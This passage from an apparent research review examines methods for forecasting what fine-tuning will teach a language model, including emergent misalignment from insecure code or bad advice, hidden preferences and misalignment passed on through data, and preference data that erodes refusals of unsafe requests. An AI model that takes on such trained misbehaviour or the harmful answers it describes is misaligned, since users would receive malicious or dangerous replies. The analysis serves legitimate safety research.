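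Liu and colleagues' data contain a better predictor, which is the effects measured on another model. The matrices measured on different starting models had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 with one another when the training method was the same, and 0.58 to 0.68 when one used DPO and the other supervised fine-tuning. Even the lowest of these is well above 0.45. A company that had already measured the effects on a small model could thus forecast those on a larger one much more accurately than any of the five predictors, though only for values it had already trained on. Chen and colleagues also found in their forecasting benchmark that earlier training runs predicted better than direct inspection. The agreement between models also supports Ye and colleagues' view that side effects depend mostly on the data.

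The similarity between persona vectors also forecast how robustly a model would keep to its trained values. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and tested whether the model would still keep to them. Sets whose persona vectors were more similar gave more robust models, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written definitions had no significant relationship with robustness.

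Unlike someone forecasting from a customer's dataset, Liu and colleagues knew which value each dataset was meant to teach, and they computed the vectors from generic examples of that value. When they used the actual DPO training pairs instead, the persona vectors improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the gradients became clearly worse. They suggest that generic examples show a stronger contrast between supporting and opposing a value. Their method therefore forecasts what else a model will learn when it is taught a known value, and someone with an unfamiliar dataset would first have to find out which values it teaches.

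### Traits that nobody has named

To project a dataset onto a trait direction, someone has to name the trait and write the two opposite prompts. This is the method's main limitation, because a company most needs to hear about the side effects it has not thought of. A longer list of traits helps, but someone still has to think of each trait on it. For example, a forecaster could have projected the dataset of outdated bird names onto evil, sycophancy and all 265 values in Sun and colleagues' test without learning that the model would respond as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

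Alternatively, a sparse autoencoder can find directions without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are active on a recognisable subject or style, such as religious texts or polite refusals. A person or a language model then has to look at examples and describe each feature.

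Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use features to propose what a preference dataset will teach before any training on it. Their reasoning starts from the idealised result of preference training,

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, π* the trained one, r the reward implied by the preferences, and β a setting that limits how far the model can move. If the reward is a sum of separate scores for concepts such as politeness, length and refusal, then training will increase whatever concepts distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not the people who built the dataset intended to reward them.

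In the main version of the test, they group features that tend to be active together, and group the preference pairs by the features that appear in either response. For each group of pairs, they calculate how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, then subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction removes differences that hold across the whole dataset, such as those that arise because preferred responses are usually longer. They also discard results that change sign between two halves of the data.

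Suppose that 200 pairs concern burglary, and that a feature for refusals appears only in the preferred response in 20 of them and only in the rejected response in 80. The score is (20 − 80)/200 = −0.3. If the score for the rest of the dataset is 0.1, the difference is −0.4, and the forecast is that training will make the model less inclined to refuse when someone asks about burglary. (These figures are invented.)

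Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset from the developers of Olmo 3, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. They found that Dolci contains examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. After DPO training on it, the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to harmful requests. The same happened in three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights, although all of them also improved by refusing fewer harmless requests. Sun and colleagues found a similar loss of safety in Olmo 3 with a different method.

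A second version of the test starts from groups of similar prompts and finds narrower effects. It predicted that the model would flatter users who proposed speculative physics ideas, write fan fiction on questionable themes, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links to its answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviours increased after training, and the links were almost always made up. Few people would have thought to check for flattery about physics, so features partly remove the need to name a trait first.

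The R² between predicted and actual changes in features was 0.9 for the main version and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many groups in the second version contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Both figures come from the model's responses to prompts in Dolci itself. They show that the model learned what distinguishes preferred responses on the kind of prompt it had trained on, which is easier to predict than a change in unrelated conversations. The main safety finding is stronger evidence because the researchers confirmed it on separate tests.

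The assumption that concepts are separate also fails in places. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, its use of tables and emojis often changed too. They also removed the fan-fiction examples they could find in the preference data, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. They found many more such examples in data from an earlier training stage, and suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened what the model already knew. A forecast from the preference data alone would have missed those earlier examples.

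Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to describe preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, for instance, the data could not reveal a preference about length. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* uses a related method and found that five to ten concepts, few enough for a person to check easily, account for much of the preference signal across six widely studied datasets. But this method takes its features from text embeddings, so it may miss associations particular to the starting model, as the embeddings did in Sun and colleagues' test with buggy code.

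Features also depend on what the autoencoder has learned to separate. Bhalla and colleagues describe flattery about physics as a combination of concepts in the prompt and the response, and no single feature represents it. For data without pairs, a forecaster could compare the training responses with the starting model's own, as the projection difference does, and look for features that separate them. With insecure code, the forecaster would probably find features for security flaws. They might also find one for malice, depending on how the starting model represents the code, but they would still have to predict that the malice feature will become active when a user asks for marriage advice.

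## Forecasting from distance to the training data

A model that has learned something harmful from a narrow dataset doesn't show it in every conversation. Some researchers expect the new behaviour to spread to prompts whose representations in the starting model are similar to those of the training prompts, and to weaken as the similarity falls. If they are right, a forecaster could rank later prompts by risk before training, without first naming a trait to look for.

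The arithmetic of a single layer shows why similarity might matter. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For training example i, let aᵢ be the input and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One training step with learning rate η changes W by −η Σ gᵢaᵢᵀ, so the output for a new input a changes by

−η Σ gᵢ(aᵢ · a).

Each training example changes the output for a new input a in proportion to the dot product of a and the example's input. If every example pushes the output in about the same direction g, the total change is −ηN(μ · a)g, where η is the learning rate, N is the number of examples and μ is their average input. Training would then not change the output for any input at right angles to μ. A real model has dozens of layers whose inputs shift during training, so this calculation makes it plausible that distance from the training data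 matters, but doesn't prove it.

### Ranking 822 prompts

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 12 combinations of six starting models, with 14 to 32 billion weights, and four datasets: the original insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. The usual eight questions for measuring emergent misalignment are too few to rank, so they drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. To make sure each prompt could draw a harmful answer, they kept only the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when its system prompt told it to be evil.

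For each prompt x, they recorded the starting model's activations a(x) at the prompt's last token. They averaged the corresponding activations over the training prompts to get a centroid μ, and defined the distance as

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ).

GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of at most 20, and compared each bin's average harm score with its distance. More distant bins tended to have lower scores in all 12 combinations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

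Two checks make this more convincing. The starting models' answers showed almost no trend (−0.07), so distance does not simply identify prompts that draw harmful answers from any model. Without the filter, on all 2,000 prompts, the correlation still averaged about −0.75 across four models trained on insecure code, so the filter did not produce the result.

The open-endedness of prompts is a possible confounder, because a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request for a translation. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly related, but the distance trend still appeared.

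Some of the nearest prompts may also belong to the training domain. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that "How do I make a quick buck?" is one of the standard test questions. A model trained on risky financial advice will plausibly answer it badly, but that bad answer is the trained behaviour, not a side effect. The paper therefore uses a classifier to check whether each answer falls outside the training domain. A similar check on the 822 prompts would show how much of the trend remains when only side effects are counted.

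### How much of the correlation a forecaster could use

The figure of −0.73 describes bin averages, and averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose that harm falls in a straight line with distance, apart from independent noise, and that the correlation for single prompts has size r. Averaging 20 neighbouring prompts leaves the trend nearly intact but divides the variance of the noise by 20, so the correlation between averages has a size of about

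r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20).

A correlation of only 0.23 across single prompts would produce the correlation of 0.73 across averages. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation between single prompts and would put two randomly chosen prompts in the right order about 57% of the time. This is a simplified model, so the real correlation for single prompts could be higher, but it is probably well below 0.73. A company could still use the averages to decide which kinds of conversation to test most heavily, but it could not rely on distance to block individual prompts.

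Li and colleagues also show the layer with the best correlation for each model, which a forecaster can't identify until the fine-tuned model has answered the prompts. Many other layers show the trend too, so this choice exaggerates the effect but did not create it. The choice of distance measure can matter more. In Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave the opposite trend from cosine distance, so a forecaster who had chosen Euclidean distance beforehand would have ranked the prompts backwards. The activation vectors in that model nearly all point the same way but differ greatly in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length.

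The harm scores also contain errors. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human scores, and on average no better with those of two other language models. Random errors partly cancel within a bin and would weaken a real trend, so they cannot explain the result. Systematic errors would not cancel, and could exaggerate the harm near a medical dataset if, for example, the judge scored every confident medical claim as harmful.

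The method also doesn't predict the overall rate of misbehaviour. The main version uses only the prompts in the training data, so datasets of good and bad medical advice on the same questions would produce identical distances. A forecaster needs another way to tell that the responses are harmful and to estimate how strongly the model will learn the harmful behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* notes that, within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for coding. Ranking the prompts within each model would not predict that difference.

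### When a random token changes the answer

Distance is a much weaker predictor among prompts that mean the same thing. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight original questions and sampled 30 answers to each variant. The meaning hardly changed, but the typical spread in average harm scores between variants was 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

Asking for a different answer format can have a similar effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code and scored its answers for harmlessness, where 100 is best. Its answers to the question about making a quick buck scored 80 in the plain version, 97 in a JSON version and 74 in a template version. Before fine-tuning, answers to all three versions scored at least 97.

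In Li and colleagues' experiment, distance had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.12 with the changes caused by random tokens, and −0.23 to 0.07 with those caused by paraphrasing. They therefore looked for a direction in the starting model's activations that would predict the changes better. For each of the 822 prompts, let aᵢ now be the starting model's average activations over a response, and yᵢ the fine-tuned model's harm score. They chose the direction v that minimises

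(1/n) Σ ((aᵢ − μ) · v − yᵢ)² + α‖v‖²,

where μ is the matching average over the training data and the last term keeps v from growing too large. A new prompt's score is (a − μ) · v.

These scores correlated with the effects of random tokens at 0.53 to 0.75, and with those of paraphrasing at 0.33 to 0.42. Li and colleagues call v a "generalization direction". Calculating it requires the starting model's activations, but also the harm scores yᵢ, which come from a model that has already been fine-tuned. A company could therefore use v to extend test results from several hundred prompts to many more, but not to predict the effects of fine-tuning before the first training run.

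### The same content written as advice or code

If misbehaviour depends on closeness to the training prompts, the format of a dataset should matter even when its content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and Woodruff's examples of unpopular tastes as programming tasks, and rewrote insecure code as advice. In one original example, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it answers that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns that answer word for word.

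On the standard test questions, changing the format reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A judge who looked only at the content of the responses would have made nearly the same forecast for both versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that some of it may be an artefact of the datasets.

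However, the rewriting changes more than distance. A function that returns an odd musical taste looks like a programmer's joke, and is weaker evidence of an unpleasant character than a sincere answer in conversation. The new format may also be easier or harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increases as training loss falls, so models trained on the two versions should reach a similar loss for the comparison to be fair.

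Rewriting insecure code as advice is the most useful test, because it should bring the training data closer to the chat questions and so increase misalignment. Li and colleagues conclude that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format, but they also report that misalignment dropped "across all tested models and datasets" after the format changed. If those datasets include the rewritten insecure code, the drop counts against their explanation.

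### One misalignment direction or several

If every harmful dataset changed a model's activations in the same direction, a forecaster could also find that direction once and check each new dataset against it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for a shared direction. They took models that had become misaligned on different datasets and subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another.

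In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) extend the claim from directions to the parts of the network that produce them. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their contribution to each copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the starting model reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial copy, and from 42% to 11% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each per condition.

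All three of those datasets consist of advice, so they cannot show whether the direction is shared with code. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with code included:

| Starting model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
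| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Soligo and colleagues' finding holds for advice and ordinary conversation, even when the topics are as different as medicine and music, but not for code.

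Two directions with a low cosine can still share a smaller component. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their own directions may reflect differences in content and style between misaligned and aligned answers, as well as misalignment. Suppose two directions share a component of length 1, and each also has a separate component of length 2 that reflects its own format. If the components are all at right angles to each other, the cosine is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, close to the 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code. This can explain the negative values only if the separate components oppose each other.

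An intervention by Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence against a universal misalignment direction. Olmo 3.1 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the component of its activations along its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing the component along the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%, so a developer who used that direction as a safeguard would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. This result comes from one model at one layer, and Li and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear whether the increase comes from the code direction in particular or from disrupting the model's activations.

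### A persona or a matter of proximity

Li and colleagues also argue directly against the idea that a misaligned model has adopted an evil persona. If it had, they reason, it should behave like a model that someone has told to be evil. They compared models trained on insecure code with their starting models under two kinds of prompting: a system prompt that told the model to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. These are the rank correlations between distance and harm on the unfiltered prompts:

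| Starting model | After fine-tuning | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | 0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompted personas show no distance trend. That is true on average for the evil system prompt, but models differ widely. In Olmo 3.1, the system prompt produced almost the same trend as fine-tuning, and in Gemma 3 it produced a strong trend in the opposite direction. Fine-tuned models consistently misbehave more near their training data, while prompted models follow no common pattern.

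This is good evidence against the claim that fine-tuning gives a model one evil character that it plays everywhere. But the persona account is compatible with the character appearing mainly in settings similar to the training data. Fine-tuning reinforces the character's responses only after certain prompts, whereas a system prompt tells the model to be evil throughout the conversation. We could then use distance from the training data to predict where the character appears, and the persona to predict what it does there.

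Distance also can't explain every result, which leaves a role for the persona account. OpenAI reports that training a model to answer incorrectly in any of many narrow domains causes emergent misalignment, but that training it to answer correctly does not. When the questions are the same, both datasets are equally far from any later prompt, so the responses must matter too. Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which users request insecure code to show a class, is similarly hard to explain by distance. These requests are probably close to the original prompts in activation space because they also ask for code, yet training on this data did not cause broad misalignment.

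Research on internal features also supports the persona side. Wang and colleagues call the feature that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o the "toxic persona". Among prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, those that activated it most were attempts to change which character the model understood itself to be playing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other's in misaligned models, compared with controls. Increasing its activity reduced the misalignment score to below 1%. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such features from content and style, so two models could share a persona feature even if their average misalignment directions differed.

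To separate the two accounts, researchers could keep the training prompts the same and change only the character that the responses imply. The assistant would give the same dangerous medical advice in both datasets, with contempt for the patient in one and with obvious concern and sincere belief in the advice in the other. Each test prompt would then be equally far from both datasets. After training both models to a similar loss, researchers would score their answers for malice and for harmful errors at a range of distances. If proximity explains the spread and the implied character adds little, both models should misbehave about equally often at each distance. If the persona account is right, the model trained on contemptuous responses should show more malice, including on distant prompts.

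Li and colleagues could also run a simpler test by asking their existing models trained on code-format data questions that call for code. Those models answered the standard questions, most of which resemble ordinary conversation. With the new questions, misalignment should return if the 52.5% reduction came from the distance between the training data and the test questions, and stay low if the code format gave weaker evidence of a harmful character.

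### What the prompt asks the model to do

Distance in activation space combines many kinds of similarity. A question about a loan resembles both other questions about money and other requests for advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity of domain or of task matters more. Their datasets combine three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For each of three starting models, they trained a separate copy on 4,100 misaligned examples from each of the 12 combinations and tested every copy on all 12.

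Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to a different task. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, would be more likely to show misalignment when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because in both the model tells the user directly what to do. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, calls this similarity between tasks "functional structure". This similarity would explain why medical advice and unpopular tastes produced similar misalignment directions in Li and colleagues' experiment, while the same medical advice written as code did not.

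Within a task, some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer than others. Askin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read 240 prompts from 29 domains and rate how much room each left as low, medium or high, without seeing any answers. "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" was rated high, and a request to check some cooking rules was rated low. Prompts with higher ratings tended to have higher misalignment rates after training. This suggests that open-endedness is a real problem in Li and colleagues' experiment. The ratings are also easy for a forecaster to make, since they require neither the dataset nor the model's activations.

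Natural prompts differ in many ways at once, so Askin and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch on artificial sequences. A domain determined which symbols could follow one another, and a task determined which part of the sequence the model should return. Each task had two valid answers, one of which the researchers arbitrarily called misaligned. They then trained the model to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain, using ten small updates. The rate of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, the rate rose by about 0 to 78 points, with the largest increase on a task whose rule also involved counting.

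Misalignment also spread further from tasks that the artificial model was already good at before the harmful training. This comparison includes only six tasks, and part of the difference arose because the harder tasks were also harder to misalign. Even so, it suggests that a forecaster should consider both how good the starting model is at the task and how close the prompts are to the training data.

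Distance to the training text is a poor guide to some cases of subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues trained student models to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each next token. When the teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring, the student gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whether the training text came from that teacher or from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the rate was 13% to 16% with the same two sources of text. This difference came from the teacher's probabilities, so measuring distances from the text would not have revealed it.

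### Forecasts from the test prompts alone

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a forecaster could predict the harmlessness of a fine-tuned model's answers from the test prompts, without looking at the training data. They projected the starting model's activations for each test prompt onto 150 random directions and squared the results. A linear regression then used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the answers would be.

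The R² on held-out prompts ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 across two training datasets (risky financial advice and insecure code) and two sets of test prompts. The typical error was 16–21 points, compared with 24–27 points when always predicting the average. Activations from the pre-trained model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, worked about as well.

Like Li and colleagues' generalization direction, the regression was derived using a model that had already been fine-tuned. A company could use it to test that model with less work, by scoring a few hundred prompts and estimating the scores for the rest, but it does not forecast the effect of an unfamiliar dataset. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the prompts alone do not determine the pattern of misalignment, because different datasets produced different patterns in a given model.

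Their comparison of training and test prompts comes closer to the distance view. They measured how much of each test prompt's activations lay within the main 128 directions of variation among the training prompts. They then measured how well fine-tuning's changes to the training prompts' activations could reproduce its change to the test prompt's activations. In a middle layer, at the last token, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in the second measure, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the final layer, the overlap with the main directions explained only 26%.

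This supports the distance view's assumption that fine-tuning affects similar prompts in similar ways. But the experiment measured changes in activations, and the activations for two prompts can shift in the same direction without both prompts leading to harmful answers. The experiment also covered only three combinations of model, training data and test prompts, all with Qwen models and LoRA.

### Comparing datasets from different domains

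A company with several customers has to decide which datasets to worry about before it chooses which prompts to test. *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 0% to 87.67% depending on the domain of the training data, and considers membership-inference scores as a predictor. Membership inference estimates whether a text was part of a model's training data, often from the probability the model assigns to the text. Before fine-tuning, such a score would indicate how familiar the model already is with the dataset.

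A model that already finds the responses probable has less to learn from them, so training should change it less. But in Askin and colleagues' artificial model, misalignment spread furthest when it started in tasks the model already performed well. A forecaster would therefore need separate measures of familiarity with the task and familiarity with the harmful responses, because a single score for the whole text combines them.

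Knowing whether the answers are correct is not enough to predict misalignment either. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions that people had answered on a public forum, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted answers caused some. OpenAI found no misalignment from correct answers generated by its own models. The forum answers may have differed from the model's usual responses in tone or quality, and popular answers are not always correct.

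The ranking of datasets also depends on how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual rates are sensitive to the small set of test questions, the choice of judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. A forecast could therefore be correct about the overall rate for two customers' datasets without showing that the resulting models need different tests.

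## Forecasting by simulating training

A forecaster who can run the starting model could also imitate the effect of training on it. In one version, the forecaster puts examples from the dataset into the prompt and asks the test questions. In another, the forecaster turns the dataset into a vector and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers. Neither method changes the weights. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess an author's intent or convert a distance into a rate.

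### Why a prompt might act like a training set

A model that sees a few English sentences with their French translations will usually translate the next one, although its weights have not changed. This is in-context learning. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of such a prompt on a layer is equivalent to a small change in the layer's weights. Let a₀ be the vector that reaches a weight matrix W when the model reads a question alone, and a₁ the vector that reaches it when examples come first. With the examples, the layer computes Wa₁. Without them, it would compute the same thing if W changed by

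ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²,

because multiplying this by a₀ gives W(a₁ − a₀), which is exactly the missing part. ΔW is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and each training example contributes a matrix of the same form to a step of fine-tuning. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to later layers and more realistic network components, and check it on simple regression problems.

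The equivalence gives limited support for forecasting, because it would hold exactly even for a nonsense prompt and so doesn't show that the implied change resembles the one training would make. The implied change also depends on a₀, so it varies with each question and token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to everything the model reads afterwards.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory that predicts behaviour. They treat a prompt as evidence about which persona the model should adopt, and steering as a change in how probable the persona was to begin with. In outline, after N examples and with steering of strength m,

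log-odds of the persona = b + sm + kN^q,

where b reflects the model's initial tendency, s and k are fitted constants, and q is less than 1, so later examples count for less than early ones. This resembles the Bayesian formula for kinds of authors, but the discount on later examples keeps the model from becoming almost certain as quickly.

The theory was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three of the sets covered psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas. With up to 128 examples in the prompt, the theory's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

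This very good fit suggests that the two ways of imitating training are closely related. It also points to a problem for both, which is that near the middle of the range, a small error in the number of examples or the steering strength produces a large error in the rate. Log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to rates of 12%, 50% and 88%. Bigelow and colleagues also took their examples and test questions from the same set, so they measured how well a model picks up a persona, not how far the persona spreads to other subjects.

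### From examples in the prompt to a rate after training

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2025), whom Li and colleagues cite, state in the subtitle of *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow in-context examples can produce broadly misaligned models. So emergent misalignment apparently doesn't require a change to the weights, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to simulate it.

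Suppose a forecaster puts examples from each of ten datasets into a model's prompt and measures the rate of misaligned answers for each dataset. These rates help predict the effects of fine-tuning only if the datasets that produce high rates in the prompt also produce high rates after fine-tuning. There seems to be no published test that compares the two rates dataset by dataset.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared models given the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models generally generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. This evidence is indirect because the experiments tested how models draw inferences from what they have learned, which may work differently from picking up a trait. If traits generalise the same way, a forecast from examples in the prompt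 would overstate how far misbehaviour spreads after training.

It is also hard to know how many examples to put in the prompt. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in a prompt improved performance as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. Performance dropped sharply once the prompt held more than 900 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. A forecaster therefore can't match a training run by putting the whole dataset in the prompt, and doesn't know which smaller number corresponds to the planned training.

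The missing test would take fairly little work because Chen and colleagues have already measured the outcomes for their forecasting benchmark. To simulate training, a researcher would show the target model 100 rows of a dataset, ask it the benchmark's multiple-choice questions directly, and count the misaligned answers. None of the forecasters Chen and colleagues describe does this. The target models were poor at predicting their own failures from such rows, but the rows might well change a model's behavior even if it can't describe the change.

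The collection by Ye and colleagues would also suit such a test, because its datasets have only about 150 examples each and would fit in a prompt. Every one of them raised its target behaviour, so the test would also need to include some of the candidates that failed to do so. Otherwise a method that always predicted a side effect would get a perfect score.

### Adding the dataset's average activation

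Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, simulate training with a vector. They call their method Manipulating Data Features (MDF), and it has three steps:

1. Run the starting model on each of the n training examples and record its activations hᵢ at the last token. The average, h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ, summarises the dataset at each layer.
2. Ask the starting model the test questions. While it answers, replace its activations a at every layer with a + αh, where α sets the strength.
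3. Count the answers that show the behaviour. Their share is the forecast.

Forecasting by simulating training requires only the training data and a way to recognise the behaviour in the answers. It doesn't need the opposite prompts for a named trait that a persona vector does.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used datasets of responses from a model instructed to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models had removed anything that visibly referred to the favourite. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset with LoRA and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?". The last two columns of the table give the changes in log-odds, the scale on which Bigelow and colleagues found that steering effects are additive.

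| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training | Forecast shift in log-odds | Actual shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 0.4 | −4.5 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. MDF predicted an increase of 0.4 to 1.0 in log-odds for every dataset, while the actual shifts ranged from −4.5 to 6.4. The pandas and UK forecasts may therefore be close only because the actual shifts happened to be about the size that MDF usually predicts.

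The method did rank the four changes correctly, with Reagan first and New York last. But the forecast increases were 12.6 percentage points for Reagan and 12.4 for pandas, and 7.6 for the UK and 7.2 for New York. The differences within each pair are so small that the order could easily reverse if the model answered the questions again.

Results on two other models were also mixed. In Qwen2.5-32B, the preference for pandas rose from 1.6% to 63.4%, against a forecast of 23.2%, and the preference for New York rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, against a forecast of 38.6%. The forecast was therefore wrong about which dataset would have the larger effect. In Gemma 3, training changed both preferences by less than 2 points. The New York forecast was close (3.6%, against 4.2% measured), while the panda forecast was zero, against 1.8% measured.

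MDF's average error over all eight combinations of model and favourite was 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for always predicting no change. MDF got the direction right in six of the eight cases, while always predicting an increase would have been right in seven.

Wang and colleagues also applied MDF to normal data, from a model with no favourite, and it predicted no notable increase in any of Qwen3-14B's four preferences. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected no preference in either this data or the data from models with a favourite. So MDF may be able to detect a hidden preference in a dataset even when it can't predict how strongly the model will learn it.

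The normal data also help explain the failure on New York. Training on them reduced the preference for New York to 0.8%, slightly lower than training on the pro-New York data did, so the drop came from fine-tuning itself. One possible reason is that the count included places the model mentioned in its reasoning before it answered. If fine-tuning shortened that reasoning, the model would have mentioned fewer cities. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result.

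### Choosing the strength after seeing the answers

The strength α has no obvious correct value. A value that is too low has no effect, and one that is too high makes the model produce repetitive nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result as our prediction". If "best" meant closest to the fine-tuned model, they would have needed to train that model before making the forecast.

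An appendix describes a different rule, which is to use the largest α at which the model still writes coherently and shows the behaviour most strongly. The published figures fit this rule better. For one dataset in the safety tests, the unsafe rate was 43.25% at α = 1, 47.25% at α = 2 and 0.5% at α = 3. The paper reported 47.25%, but the rate after training was 41.85%, so α = 1 would have given a better forecast.

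So they probably did not fit α to the outcomes, but choosing the α that gives the highest rate still makes the forecast less meaningful. The range includes α = 0, which gives the starting model's rate, so this rule can never predict a decrease and could not have gotten the New York forecast right. It also tends to exaggerate small effects, because random variation between settings can only push the maximum up.

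Injection underestimates large effects. For Reagan, the forecast reached about 20% at α = 2, then fell at α = 3 as the model's answers broke down. Training raised the same preference to 98.4% without destroying the model's ability to write. Injection can't reach that rate in this model at any strength, so a forecaster couldn't distinguish a dataset with a moderate effect from one with an overwhelming one.

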